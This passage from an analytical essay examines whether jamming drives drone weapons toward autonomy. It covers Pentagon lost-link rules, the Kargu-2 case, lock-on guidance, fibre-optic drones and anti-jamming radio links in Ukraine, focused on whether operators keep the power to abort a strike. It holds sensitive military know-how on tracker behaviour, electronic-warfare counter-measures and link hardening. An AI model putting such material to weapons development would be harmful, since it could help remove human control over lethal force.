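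Cost limits the argument as well. A military may well pay for protected radios on a missile worth millions of dollars, but it may not for a drone worth a few hundred. The enemy's policy matters too. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines. Scharre's argument shows that militaries could often keep a person involved under jamming, but cost or competition may lead them not to.

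### The Pentagon's rule for a lost link

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, set a design rule for semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms", such as a homing missile carried by a drone. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon had to be designed not to select and engage any individual target or "specific target group" that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

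The rule thus prohibited a weapon from choosing new targets after losing its link, but did not require it to break off an attack on a target that a person had already chosen. The directive does not explain why, but the reason is fairly clear. A semi-autonomous weapon needs an operator only to select the target, so if the link fails after that, the software continues the attack it was already assigned. The operator can no longer reconsider, but the Pentagon's definition of such weapons never guaranteed that ability.

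The freedom this leaves the weapon depends on what counts as a group. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, gives a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla as examples. A model of tank does not count. An operator can therefore choose a flotilla and let the weapon pick a ship from it, but cannot choose "enemy tanks" in general and still call the weapon semi-autonomous.

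Both versions exclude munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones. An FPV drone flown by hand all the way to the target probably falls outside the directive for the same reason, and adding lock-on guidance would probably bring it in. The 2012 rule on lost links was narrower still and did not apply to a homing missile fired from a crewed aircraft.

The 2012 directive still allowed a weapon that fell outside the rule if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

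The 2023 directive omits the sentence about lost communications. A weapon that starts choosing new targets when its link fails would now generally count as autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon must have no mode designed to work autonomously. It would need senior approval unless an exception applied, such as the one for supervised defence against attacks on a base. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

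| What the weapon does after losing its link | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Continues towards a target that a person selected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Selects a new target | Barred for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, unless senior officials approve | Generally makes the weapon autonomous, so it needs senior approval |
| Cannot finish the attack as its operators intended | Must end the attack or seek operator input if it cannot finish in the intended time | Same, and the limits now include the intended area |

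Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, and wrote that it revised the original policy without radically changing it. That seems right about lost links, since senior officials could approve exceptions before and after 2023. But engineers no longer have a plain instruction for what to do when the radio fails, and must work it out from the definitions.

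The rule in the last row of the table is more useful for aborts than the one that disappeared. It says that a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon can only end the attack. The directive therefore requires, in effect, some onboard abort logic, although a drone that is still within the intended time and area may continue.

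The 2023 directive comes closest to protecting the power to abort in its definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. Operators of such a weapon must be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon has failed, and the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure. On a literal reading, a weapon would not qualify if its only abort command travels over a link that an enemy can easily jam. But the directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

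Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Before the 2023 revision, no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the senior review, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. CSIS took this as proof of how demanding the review was. Another possible reason is that the armed forces could meet most of their needs with homing weapons that did not require the review.

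CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon's 2023 directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum also calls for "controllability", the ability to monitor an AI system and take corrective action. Operators can do neither once they lose the link to a weapon, so a new directive could reasonably include an explicit rule for that case again. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 directive remains the latest confirmed version.

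Congress may add its own requirements. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That wording alone would not ensure that a strike could be aborted, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can recall.

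### Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that a weapon of this kind had already been used in combat. In March 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, had launched an offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four propellers and a warhead, which it called a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

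The panel's report did not establish that a machine had hunted and killed people on its own, although many news outlets took it to mean that this had happened for the first time. The panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or anyone killed in such an attack. Its sentence about connectivity describes how the weapons were programmed, not whether an operator was connected during any given strike. The phrase "remotely engaged" suggests that an operator was involved in at least some of the attacks. The head of STM, the drone's manufacturer, said that it could not attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

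The manufacturer had an obvious interest in denying the story. But the panel was monitoring the arms embargo on Libya, so the drone's presence mattered much more to its work than how the drone found its targets. Wreckage can show a drone's model, but usually not whether a person chose the target or whether the link was working at the time.

Libya is also weak evidence that jamming drives autonomy. The panel described a Turkish system that disabled Haftar's drones by jamming them. It did not say that Haftar's forces had jammed the Kargu-2, or that the government's side had used the Kargu-2 without a link because of jamming. STM has advertised an option to abort the drone's mission in flight, so even if the drone attacked on its own in Libya, an operator with a working link may still have been able to stop it.

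## 2022 to 2026: jamming in Ukraine and the spread of lock-on guidance

Ukraine is a better test than Libya of whether jamming drives autonomy. Russia was jamming drones along most of the front by 2023, and lock-on guidance was still rare in 2024. This order fits the claim that jamming pushed both armies towards self-guidance. But lock-on guidance also solved other problems for FPV crews, some of which would have justified it without jamming.

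### How many drones jamming stopped

In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. RUSI also estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front. On a front of about 1,200 kilometres, that is roughly 120 systems or more.

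James Patton Rogers, a drone specialist at the University of Southern Denmark, told Business Insider that the loss figures were probably too high and that most of the lost drones were cheap commercial models used for surveillance. The total also includes losses from all causes, and without a count of flights, we can't calculate the share that ended in a loss.

A Russian counter-drone unit near Bakhmut said that 90 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones never reached their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit had an interest in praising its own work, but Ukrainian operators gave CSIS a similar figure for its March 2025 study, saying that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time. But the Ukrainian figure includes failures from pilot error and from hills that block the signal, and EurAsian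 Times also mentions distance and terrain. So 90 percent is probably a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but it probably overstates the share of drones that jammers stopped.

Jajcay's count, in which jamming ended about 34 percent of the team's sorties, is better evidence because it separates the causes, but it covers only one team over six months.

The Institute for the Study of War reported in late 2024 that the share of Russian drones "lost" to Ukrainian jamming had risen to 45 percent over two months, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. These were long-range Shahed types, which at the time mostly flew to fixed coordinates using satellite navigation. Jamming sent them off course but did not remove anyone's ability to abort a strike, since most had no operator.

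By 2026 the jamming had become patchier. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, found that makers of FPV drones had spread their radio links over a much wider range of frequencies. Jammers along the front could no longer cover them all, which left persistent gaps. Russia has also begun jamming the Starlink satellite links that many of Ukraine's longer-range drones use. One such jamming complex costs about $1.5 million and could in theory cover 20 square kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s newest drones don’t need Starlink*. Its strong signal makes it easy to find, and a Ukrainian regiment recently hit two.

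Even patchy jamming causes heavy losses when so many drones are in use. According to Molloy, Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. If jamming stopped a third of them, as it did with Jajcay's drones, Ukraine would have lost nearly 70,000 a month to jamming.

### How a drone follows a marked target

Once the operator marks a target, the software has to find it again in each new picture and steer the drone towards it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a widely used module for this, the TFL-1. CSIS describes one algorithm that tracks the target, another that flies the drone, and a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline.

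Finding the target again is fairly easy because it appears in almost the same place from one picture to the next, so the software only needs to search nearby. Video usually has about 30 pictures, or frames, a second. Between frames, a drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers less than a metre, and a person walking covers about five centimetres. If the target has moved left of centre, the drone turns left until the target is centred again. The drone repeats this many times a second until it hits the target, unless the target outruns it or something hides the target.

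The simplest trackers follow contrast. They store a small patch of the picture around the operator's mark and find the closest match in the next frame. Walleye's television camera did something similar in 1967. Other trackers detect movement against the background, which works for a truck on a road only while it is moving. Neither kind identifies the object, so the drone will fly into whatever the operator marked, even if it is a haystack.

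Other software recognises types of object. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled pictures until it can tell a tank from a truck or a person. A drone with this software may be able to find its target again after smoke or a tree has hidden it, and can suggest targets before the operator notices them. One Ukrainian product in the CSIS study, ZIR, recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Recognising civilian vehicles could help a drone avoid civilians or attack soldiers, who often drive such vehicles.

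The difference affects what the weapon could do without a link. Software that only matches patches can break off an attack when it loses the match, but it cannot detect that the target was wrong from the start. Software that recognises objects could in principle end the attack if the "tank" turned out, at closer range, to be a tractor.

Recognition also brings lock-on guidance closer to onboard target selection. The American-designed Hornet drone finds targets by itself, and its operator only approves each one, according to Euromaidan Press. Removing the approval step would make the Hornet a weapon that selects its own targets, and would probably require no hardware changes.

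### When the tracker follows the wrong thing

A contrast tracker has to keep updating its stored patch because the target appears to grow and change shape as the drone approaches. If another vehicle briefly covers part of the target, the new patch may include some of that vehicle, and the drone may then follow it instead. Recognition software may mistake one truck for another when the two cross. The CSIS study mentions difficulty tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets, and says that dense urban surroundings often confuse both sensors and trained operators.

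There appears to be no well-documented case from Ukraine of a locked-on drone drifting to another object and hitting it. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the drone destroys its own computer on impact, nobody receives the last pictures if the video link has failed, and both armies mostly publish their successes.

Such cases are hard to establish, as Russia's Lancet shows. The Lancet is a winged drone with a longer range and a bigger warhead than a typical FPV. In June 2023, Molloy recounts, one chased a Ukrainian rocket launcher near Avdiivka and narrowly missed it after the crew had jumped out. Russian videos from later that year appeared to show Lancets with a lock-on function, but a miss looks the same from the ground whether a tracker or a pilot is steering.

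The Lancet usually works with a second drone, which finds the target and stays overhead to confirm the damage. The second drone's operator could notice a civilian approaching even after the Lancet's own video had failed, but the Russians could then abort the strike only if the Lancet could still receive a command.

### Where the 70 to 80 percent comes from

Most of the commonly quoted numbers on lock-on guidance, including the rise in success from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, come from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study. Several of Bondar's interviewees, from different military organisations and companies, agreed on the success rates. This is some evidence for the rates, although people in a small industry may repeat the same number to one another. The study does not include a log of sorties or a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

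CSIS also reports that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates, since a crew would need about eight drones per hit on average at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. But the improvement depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, so the software would roughly double their success rate, while it would multiply an average crew's rate by about five.

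These rates measure how often drones hit what they were aimed at. A drone that struck a civilian van would count as a success if its operator had mistaken the van for a military one. The rates also do not show how often operators wanted to cancel a strike after locking on, or how often they managed to do so.

A Ukrainian trial in September 2026 provides firmer evidence about hits. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) calls it the first trial on such a scale under a single scenario. Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, ran it with the defence ministry. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Two hits in three attempts earned a pass, and six of the seven manufacturers passed, according to Центр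 журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026) ("The defence ministry and Brave1 tested drones with AI guidance").

That result is about what one would expect from Bondar's figures. A drone that hits three times in four has an 84 percent chance of passing such a test, so about six in seven such drones should pass. However, a drone that hits only half the time would have an even chance of passing, so three attempts reveal little about any one product.

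The ministry recommended buying the products that passed the trial, and passing depended only on hits. Manufacturers therefore gained nothing in the trial by giving the pilot a good way to call off the drone.

### How many drones have lock-on guidance

According to CSIS, Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and ordered 10,000 with AI features, or about one for every 200 built.

There appears to be no public figure for the share of strike drones with lock-on guidance in late 2026, but there are signs that it has grown. Successful strikes using AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September, according to *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry gave no starting number, so the increase could be from 100 strikes a month to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Ukrainian units use more than 70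 kinds of systems with AI or machine vision to strike targets. Euromaidan Press reports a "growing share" of strike drones that can lock on without a live link, but it also gives no figure.

The ministry aims to put machine vision on every drone at the front, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* ("AI has begun to control drones on the battlefield"), from August 2026. This was still a goal, so many drones presumably lacked machine vision then.

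If 70 percent of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones trail a fibre-optic cable, as Vivdych reports, then at most about 30 percent depend on a radio link that a jammer could cut. The cabled drones could also have tracking software, but they wouldn't need it to withstand jamming.

### Cancelling while the link still works

CSIS found that Ukrainian operators can generally override a drone's autonomous functions, but the study describes more limited control in its most detailed example, the VGI-9. Drone manufacturers say this is among the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine. After it locks on to a target, a pilot who still has a link can make small corrections, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest. That might move the impact by a metre or two, which would not save someone standing beside the tank.

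It is unclear whether a VGI-9 pilot can also release the lock. A TFL-1 pilot hands over control by flipping a switch, and the same switch would probably take control back, but CSIS does not describe this either. A drone that still accepts small corrections has a working receiver, so adding a release would mainly require a software change. If some of these drones lack a release, it is because their designers left it out, not because of jamming.

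The time available to cancel a strike depends on where the link fails. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. The table shows how long a reason to cancel could still arrive in time to stop the strike if the jammer is at the target. The figures are again based on a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, with 3 seconds for the operator to react and the signal to reach the drone.

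| Lock-on range | Link fails 300 m from the target | Link fails 200 m from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | none | 0.6 s |
| 1 km | 22.2 s | 25.8 s |
| 2 km | 58.2 s | 61.8 s |

The early systems, which recognised targets at 300 metres, gave the operator almost no chance to reconsider. At 1 kilometre, an operator facing this kind of jammer keeps the link for all but the last 7 to 11 seconds of the approach. These times may be a little generous, because CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds, which would use up most of the 3-second allowance before the operator had reacted. Larger jammers can cut the link much earlier.

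A longer lock-on range also means the operator commits to the attack with a worse view. A vehicle at 1 kilometre looks less than a third as wide as it does at 300 metres. The picture improves as the drone approaches, and the operator may then see that a truck that looked military is an ambulance. Locking on from farther away therefore gives the operator more time to cancel the strike and probably more reasons to do so.

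### After the link fails

The defence ministry said in a statement reported by ForUA that some Ukrainian systems keep flying towards the marked object after they lose contact with the operator. It also stressed that a human makes the final decision about choosing and striking a target. Both claims can be true only because the human decides before the link fails, after which nobody can change the decision.

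Euromaidan Press presented the intercepted clip as another example of a drone continuing after it lost the signal. The clip is weak evidence of that, because the signal losses came before the lock.

The VGI-9 can also get through jamming before it locks on to a target. CSIS explains that when the signal weakens, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. If the link then fails completely, the pilot cannot turn the drone back, but the drone has nothing to attack because no target has been marked. The pilot can decide again once the picture returns, so losing the link for ten seconds in the middle of the flight is much less serious than losing it for the last ten seconds.

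Russia has a similar weapon in the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that volunteers and civilian engineers developed it in garage workshops, and that the state paid for mass production after it had proved itself in combat. On some Molniyas, the operator reportedly marks the target and the drone continues towards it if the link fails. Others have flown without an antenna. There is little public evidence of what a locked-on Molniya does after losing its link. If the reports are right, its operator, like a Ukrainian one, cannot abort the strike after the link fails.

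### Hills, pilots and the price of a hit

Molloy's account supports the claim that jamming caused the change. Molloy writes that drone makers added terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable "in response to EW-induced guidance disruption" (EW is electronic warfare). CSIS's study of Russia lists jamming and heavy losses among the pressures that moved Russia beyond remote control. But when CSIS examined why FPV strikes failed in Ukraine, jamming was only one of four problems it found, along with terrain, the difficulty of flying, and moving targets.

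Terrain can cut the link as a jammer does. Suppose the operator's antenna is 10 metres up and 10 kilometres from the target across flat ground. A row of 20-metre trees stands 500 metres in front of the target. Once the drone drops below about 20 metres, the trees block the direct path of the signal. If the drone descends one metre for every ten it flies, this happens about 200 metres from the target, or about seven seconds before impact at 100 kilometres an hour. A portable jammer at the target with a 200-metre radius would cut the link at the same point. Crews can send up a second drone to relay the signal over the trees, but they don't always have one.

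The operator loses the power to abort whether trees or a jammer block the signal. But the seconds lost to trees would be lost even against an enemy with no jammers, so they can't be attributed to jamming.

Skilled pilots are also scarce. An FPV pilot has to control the drone's tilt, direction and power by hand, often under fire. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, so it benefits from software that new operators can learn in a day or less, even when jamming doesn't cut the radio link between pilot and drone.

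Moving targets are harder still. The VGI-9 can follow a vehicle travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour. With a delay of two to three seconds, a vehicle at that speed would be 44 to 67 metres from where the pilot saw it. CSIS concludes that the delay alone can make self-guidance necessary against a fast vehicle.

Even without jamming, an army would have good reason to buy The Fourth Law's module, because it could lower the average cost of a hit. The module costs about $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 (an assumption, but plausible for a small FPV), a $100 module adds 20 percent to its price. The module would pay for itself if it raised the success rate from 15 percent to just over 18 percent. If it raised the rate to 75 percent, the average cost of a hit would fall from about $3,300 to $800.

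The technology was also already available. Skydio, an American company whose drones Ukraine uses for reconnaissance, first developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that filmed athletes. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, reports that a Ukrainian company that grew rich selling pet cameras now equips FPV drones with image recognition. Cheap cameras and chips might have brought lock-on guidance to small drones within a few years even without jamming, but jamming probably sped up the change.

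Jajcay's record allows a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from overcoming jamming. If lock-on guidance had saved every sortie that the team lost to jamming, the success rate would have risen by at most 34 percentage points. The interviewees in the CSIS study reported a rise of about 60 points. If both figures are right and the units were comparable, overcoming jamming explains at most a little over half of the gain. But the units may not have been comparable, since a crew attacking a heavily defended stretch of front could easily have lost twice as many drones to jamming.

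Fibre-optic drones also help separate the motives. A cable keeps the link working through jamming and behind hills but does not help an unskilled pilot, so the National Guard's rapid move to cable suggests that lost links were a more urgent problem for it than a shortage of skill. Yet strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold in the same year, when cable was already a common answer to jamming. Some of that growth may have come from crews who could not get cable or could not accept its weight. The rest probably came from crews who wanted more hits from fewer drones and less experienced pilots. These crews would have reason to keep lock-on guidance even if the jamming stopped. With a working link, however, they could still call off an attack if the software let them release the lock.

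## From 2024: cables and radio links that keep working under jamming

The fibre-optic drone, which both armies in Ukraine now fly in large numbers, is the best evidence that jamming need not end human control. It carries a spool of glass fibre, thinner than fishing line, that unwinds behind it and connects it to the operator, as wire did for the Hs 293B. Braszko (2025), in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a guide for US soldiers, explains that the video and the commands both travel along the fibre. Unless the fibre breaks, the operator keeps video and control until impact, however strong the jammer beside the target is.

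The cable also gives the operator more reasons to abort. Braszko notes that the sharper picture makes it easier to tell inflatable decoys from real vehicles. A radio drone would probably lose its signal on entering a large shed or hangar, but a Ukrainian team commander told the Kyiv Independent that fibre drones are great for flying inside to see what is there before striking.

Some fibre drones land beside a road, stop their engines and wait for a vehicle. The operator therefore has more time to watch and think than with an ordinary FPV drone, which cannot linger. But the attack may last only a few seconds, so the operator has to do most of the thinking before the drone takes off again.

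If the cable breaks, the video and command links fail together. The operator then cannot see the target or call off the strike.

### How many drones use a cable

Russia first used fibre-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. The Ukrainians depended on a single supply route, which the drones could watch and attack despite jamming. According to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026), the drones helped make Ukraine's position there unsustainable, and Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine copied the idea, and within months its armed forces had approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs.

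StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) estimates that 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's use fibre. Delivery figures suggest the Ukrainian estimate is about right. Denys Shmyhal, a former defence minister, said the armed forces had received 352,000 fibre-optic FPV drones since July 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Over about six months, that is nearly 60,000 a month. Molloy put Ukraine's total drone use in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month, so fibre would account for up to 29 percent. Shmyhal's total leaves out drones from volunteers and those that units buy with points for confirmed hits, so the true share could be a little higher.

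It has probably risen since. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that these deliveries took less than four months, a pace almost three times the 2025 monthly average. Vivdych reports 70 percent for one force, the National Guard.

The share of Russian attack drones flown on fibre seems to vary widely along the front. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv that still saw mostly radio-controlled FPVs, because Russia lacked trained operators for fibre drones. By May 2026, according to Gwara Media (2026), a Ukrainian drone operator in the same region said that 90 percent of the drones Russia used for attacks in the combat area were on fibre. The accounts come from different months and may also describe different stretches of the front. If StrategyPage is even roughly right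 about Russia as a whole, 90 percent is far from typical.

### Range, weight, snagging and price

Fibre drones typically flew 10 to 20 kilometres in mid-2025, and some units had reached 32, a Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press (2025). Gwara Media's drone operator said that Russian spools had since grown from 20 or 30 kilometres to 50. By November 2026 a Chinese company was selling 100-kilometre reels in Russia, according to Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*. A drone carrying such a reel may not fly the full 100 kilometres, because it has to lift the reel's weight.

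A longer spool weighs more and leaves less capacity for explosives, unless the manufacturer builds a bigger drone. The Institute for the Study of War reported that a cable would mean a smaller warhead and a shorter range for Russia's fixed-wing Molniya. Russia evidently accepted those limits. In November 2026 it stepped up its use of fibre-guided Molniyas in several parts of the front, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

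Accounts differ on how easily the cable snags. The soldier who spoke to Euromaidan Press said that long flights have to be low and straight. Braszko writes that fast drones can pay out cable without tangling it, even in forests, but that circling an object can easily break it. Both accounts suggest that turning is the main danger. A fibre drone that climbs away for a second approach, as Delilah can, may therefore break its own cable. Its pilot may have to crash the drone to abort, which is a reason to continue the strike instead.

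Fibre has also become expensive recently, as data centres for artificial intelligence need a great deal of it. A Ukrainian drone firm has reported a tenfold price rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*. The Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, relaying the *Financial Times* in November 2026, reported that the price had risen from about $4 to $30 a kilometre since spring. At those prices, fibre for a 20-kilometre flight has gone from about $80 to $600, while a lock-on module costs $50 to $100. A unit that mainly wants to get past a jammer near the target now has a strong financial reason to choose the module and give up the chance to abort in the last seconds.

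### Hopping between frequencies

Beyond the reach of a cable, a drone needs a radio link. One way to protect the link is *frequency hopping*, in which the transmitter and receiver switch frequencies together in a secret order. A jammer without that order has to spread its power across all the frequencies at once. If there are 100 of equal width, only a hundredth of its power falls on the one in use, a reduction of 20 decibels.

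The enemy can respond by increasing the jamming power or by jamming only some of the frequencies, which spoils part of each message. A fast enough jammer can detect each hop and transmit on the new frequency before the link moves on. Designers counter these methods by making the link hop faster and repeat information, so the receiver can reconstruct a message from the parts that get through.

Drone makers in Ukraine have used a cruder version of the idea, moving drones to frequencies that the enemy's jammers don't cover. In Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, Ihor Shutyi, who commands an electronic-warfare company in a Ukrainian brigade, recalls that in early 2024 a jammer on a pickup could make Russian FPVs drop in front of it. By that summer the company needed four or five jamming modules to cover the frequencies in use, and by autumn seven. Infantry could barely carry that much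 equipment, and a pickup's generator could not power it.

The main counter-measure is therefore to cover more frequencies, which quickly becomes expensive. Molloy found that jammers along the front had persistent gaps by 2026, which suggests that the radio links were ahead of the jammers. This may also explain why Russian jamming has shifted to the video link, which carries far more data and is harder to protect.

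### Antennas that favour the operator

A *directional antenna* is more sensitive in some directions than in others. On a drone flying towards a jammer, an antenna that faces backwards picks up the operator well and the jammer badly. If it favours the operator by a factor of 100, the drone can get ten times closer to the jammer than it otherwise would before the link fails. The Hs 293's antenna gave the bomber above it a similar advantage over jammers on ships.

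A small drone has little room for such an antenna, and the advantage disappears if the drone turns or if a jammer is behind it. A group of small antennas can adapt by combining their signals to cancel interference from one direction. But four antennas can cancel at most three jammers in different directions, so the enemy can respond by using more. Russia's Shaheds carry such antennas to protect satellite navigation, but Beskrestnov said Ukrainian jamming had still denied them it over Kyiv on 2 December 2026.

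### Relays and mesh networks

A relay shortens the last leg of the operator's signal. If a second drone passes on the commands from 1 kilometre away, the signal arrives 100 times stronger than it would from a transmitter of the same power 10 kilometres away. In a *mesh network*, every drone can relay messages for the others, so a message can take another route if one drone crashes or loses its link.

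Many Russian drones now use mesh radios. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* says that Ukrainian jamming worked so well that it forced Russian developers to turn first to fibre and then to mesh modems, both from China. This is strong evidence against the simple argument that jamming makes autonomy inevitable. Jamming pushed Russia towards better links as well as self-guiding weapons, and there are Molniya drones of both kinds.

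Ukraine can respond by shooting down the relays. Its units have used FPV drones against Russian fixed-wing drones since mid-2024, according to Shutyi. It can also try to stop China from selling the modems, although they are ordinary catalogue items. Jamming still works at least some of the time. Beskrestnov said that jamming had cut the radio link of the Shaheds under direct control over Kyiv. If those drones were using mesh modems, jamming worked despite them.

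### Starlink on drones

A satellite link resists jamming near the target because the drone's antenna points at the sky and picks up little interference from the ground. The operator can also be anywhere. Both armies have put terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on strike drones.

Russia could not buy Starlink terminals legally, but it smuggled them in through other countries. By the end of 2025 it had put them on drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the front, according to *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026). Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that such drones resisted jamming and operators controlled them in real time (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals*, 2026).

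An operator with that kind of control could abort a strike at long range. According to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026), Shaheds that reportedly carried Starlink hit a civilian train in Kharkiv Oblast on 27 January 2026. If the report is right and the link was working, the operators could have turned the drones away.

The counter-measure that worked best against Russia came from the supplier, SpaceX. On 5 February it cut off Starlink terminals that had not been registered in Ukraine, according to OSW (2026). It also began shutting off terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour. The registration requirement carried a risk for Ukraine too, because many of its units had bought their own terminals. One Ukrainian service member told Euromaidan Press that "half the stuff is off the books."

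In July, Ukrainian drone crews told Reuters that Russia had put jammers near towns and military facilities, and that some could disrupt Starlink, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones* (2026). The best known of these, Volna Kupol Garant, directs interference at the passing satellite so that it cannot receive signals from terminals below. The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026) quotes a Russian defence-industry source as saying that dozens of these systems could make Starlink collapse temporarily.

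The analysts who spoke to The Insider doubted this. Thomas Withington, of RUSI, calculated that an area of 20 square kilometres means a range of about 2.5 kilometres, and said that a drone could fly around it. That is true if the jammer is on the way to the target, but if it is beside the target, a drone flying at 160 kilometres an hour would spend its last 56 seconds inside the jammed area. Another analyst, Anton Zemlianyi, expects Russia to put the first systems near critical sites, where they would most reduce an operator's ability to abort.

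Jamming of this kind disrupts the video first, because the video travels from the drone up to the satellite. Commands travel down to the drone, so an abort could in principle still arrive, but a Starlink terminal needs traffic in both directions and would probably lose the connection altogether.

### When the supplier sets the limit

In October 2026 Ukraine also had trouble with the supplier. Its drone crews use Starshield, a military version of Starlink, to intercept Russian drones and to strike targets up to 200 kilometres behind the front. On 14 October Beskrestnov reported that the terminals now worked only at speeds up to about 160 kilometres an hour (The Insider, *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*, 2026). Ukraine's forces had received no warning, and some missions failed. The limit lasted ten days. A second one followed in November, according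 to Zoria's *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (2026).

Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that SpaceX told Ukraine there were no restrictions and blamed a technical problem, an explanation President Volodymyr Zelensky did not believe. Musk has said that the use of Starshield is up to the US government, which has not commented.

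Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a report that three days into the November limits, every mission using the service had failed. That probably applies only to some missions, such as chasing jet-powered Shaheds, because a soldier near Kupiansk told Cook that the restrictions made the work slower and harder. Zelensky said interceptors lose contact with their operators once they exceed the limit. A strike drone that sped up in its final dive could also lose its link, just when the operator might need to abort.

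Better radios cannot protect an army from a supplier that switches off its service. Ihor Lutsenko, a Ukrainian serviceman, has argued that Ukraine's most reliable solution is to build its own satellite system. Equipping weapons to guide themselves is a cheaper solution.

Russia had to fall back on older systems after losing Starlink. Kolomychenko writes that one of them, the Gonets satellite network, is so slow that it can carry only short text messages. An operator couldn't steer a drone over such a network, but an abort is a short message, so the network might still deliver one in time.

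### Why an abort is easier to protect than steering

A slow link can tolerate more jamming than a fast one because the transmitter can put more energy into each bit, the basic unit of data. In a *spread-spectrum* link, the transmitter turns each bit into a long pattern of pulses across a wide band of frequencies. The receiver has a copy of the pattern and uses it to add the pulses together. The signal builds up while most of the interference cancels out, and a longer pattern increases this advantage.

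The amount of jamming that such a link tolerates is roughly:

tolerable jamming-to-signal ratio = bandwidth / (data rate × safety margin)

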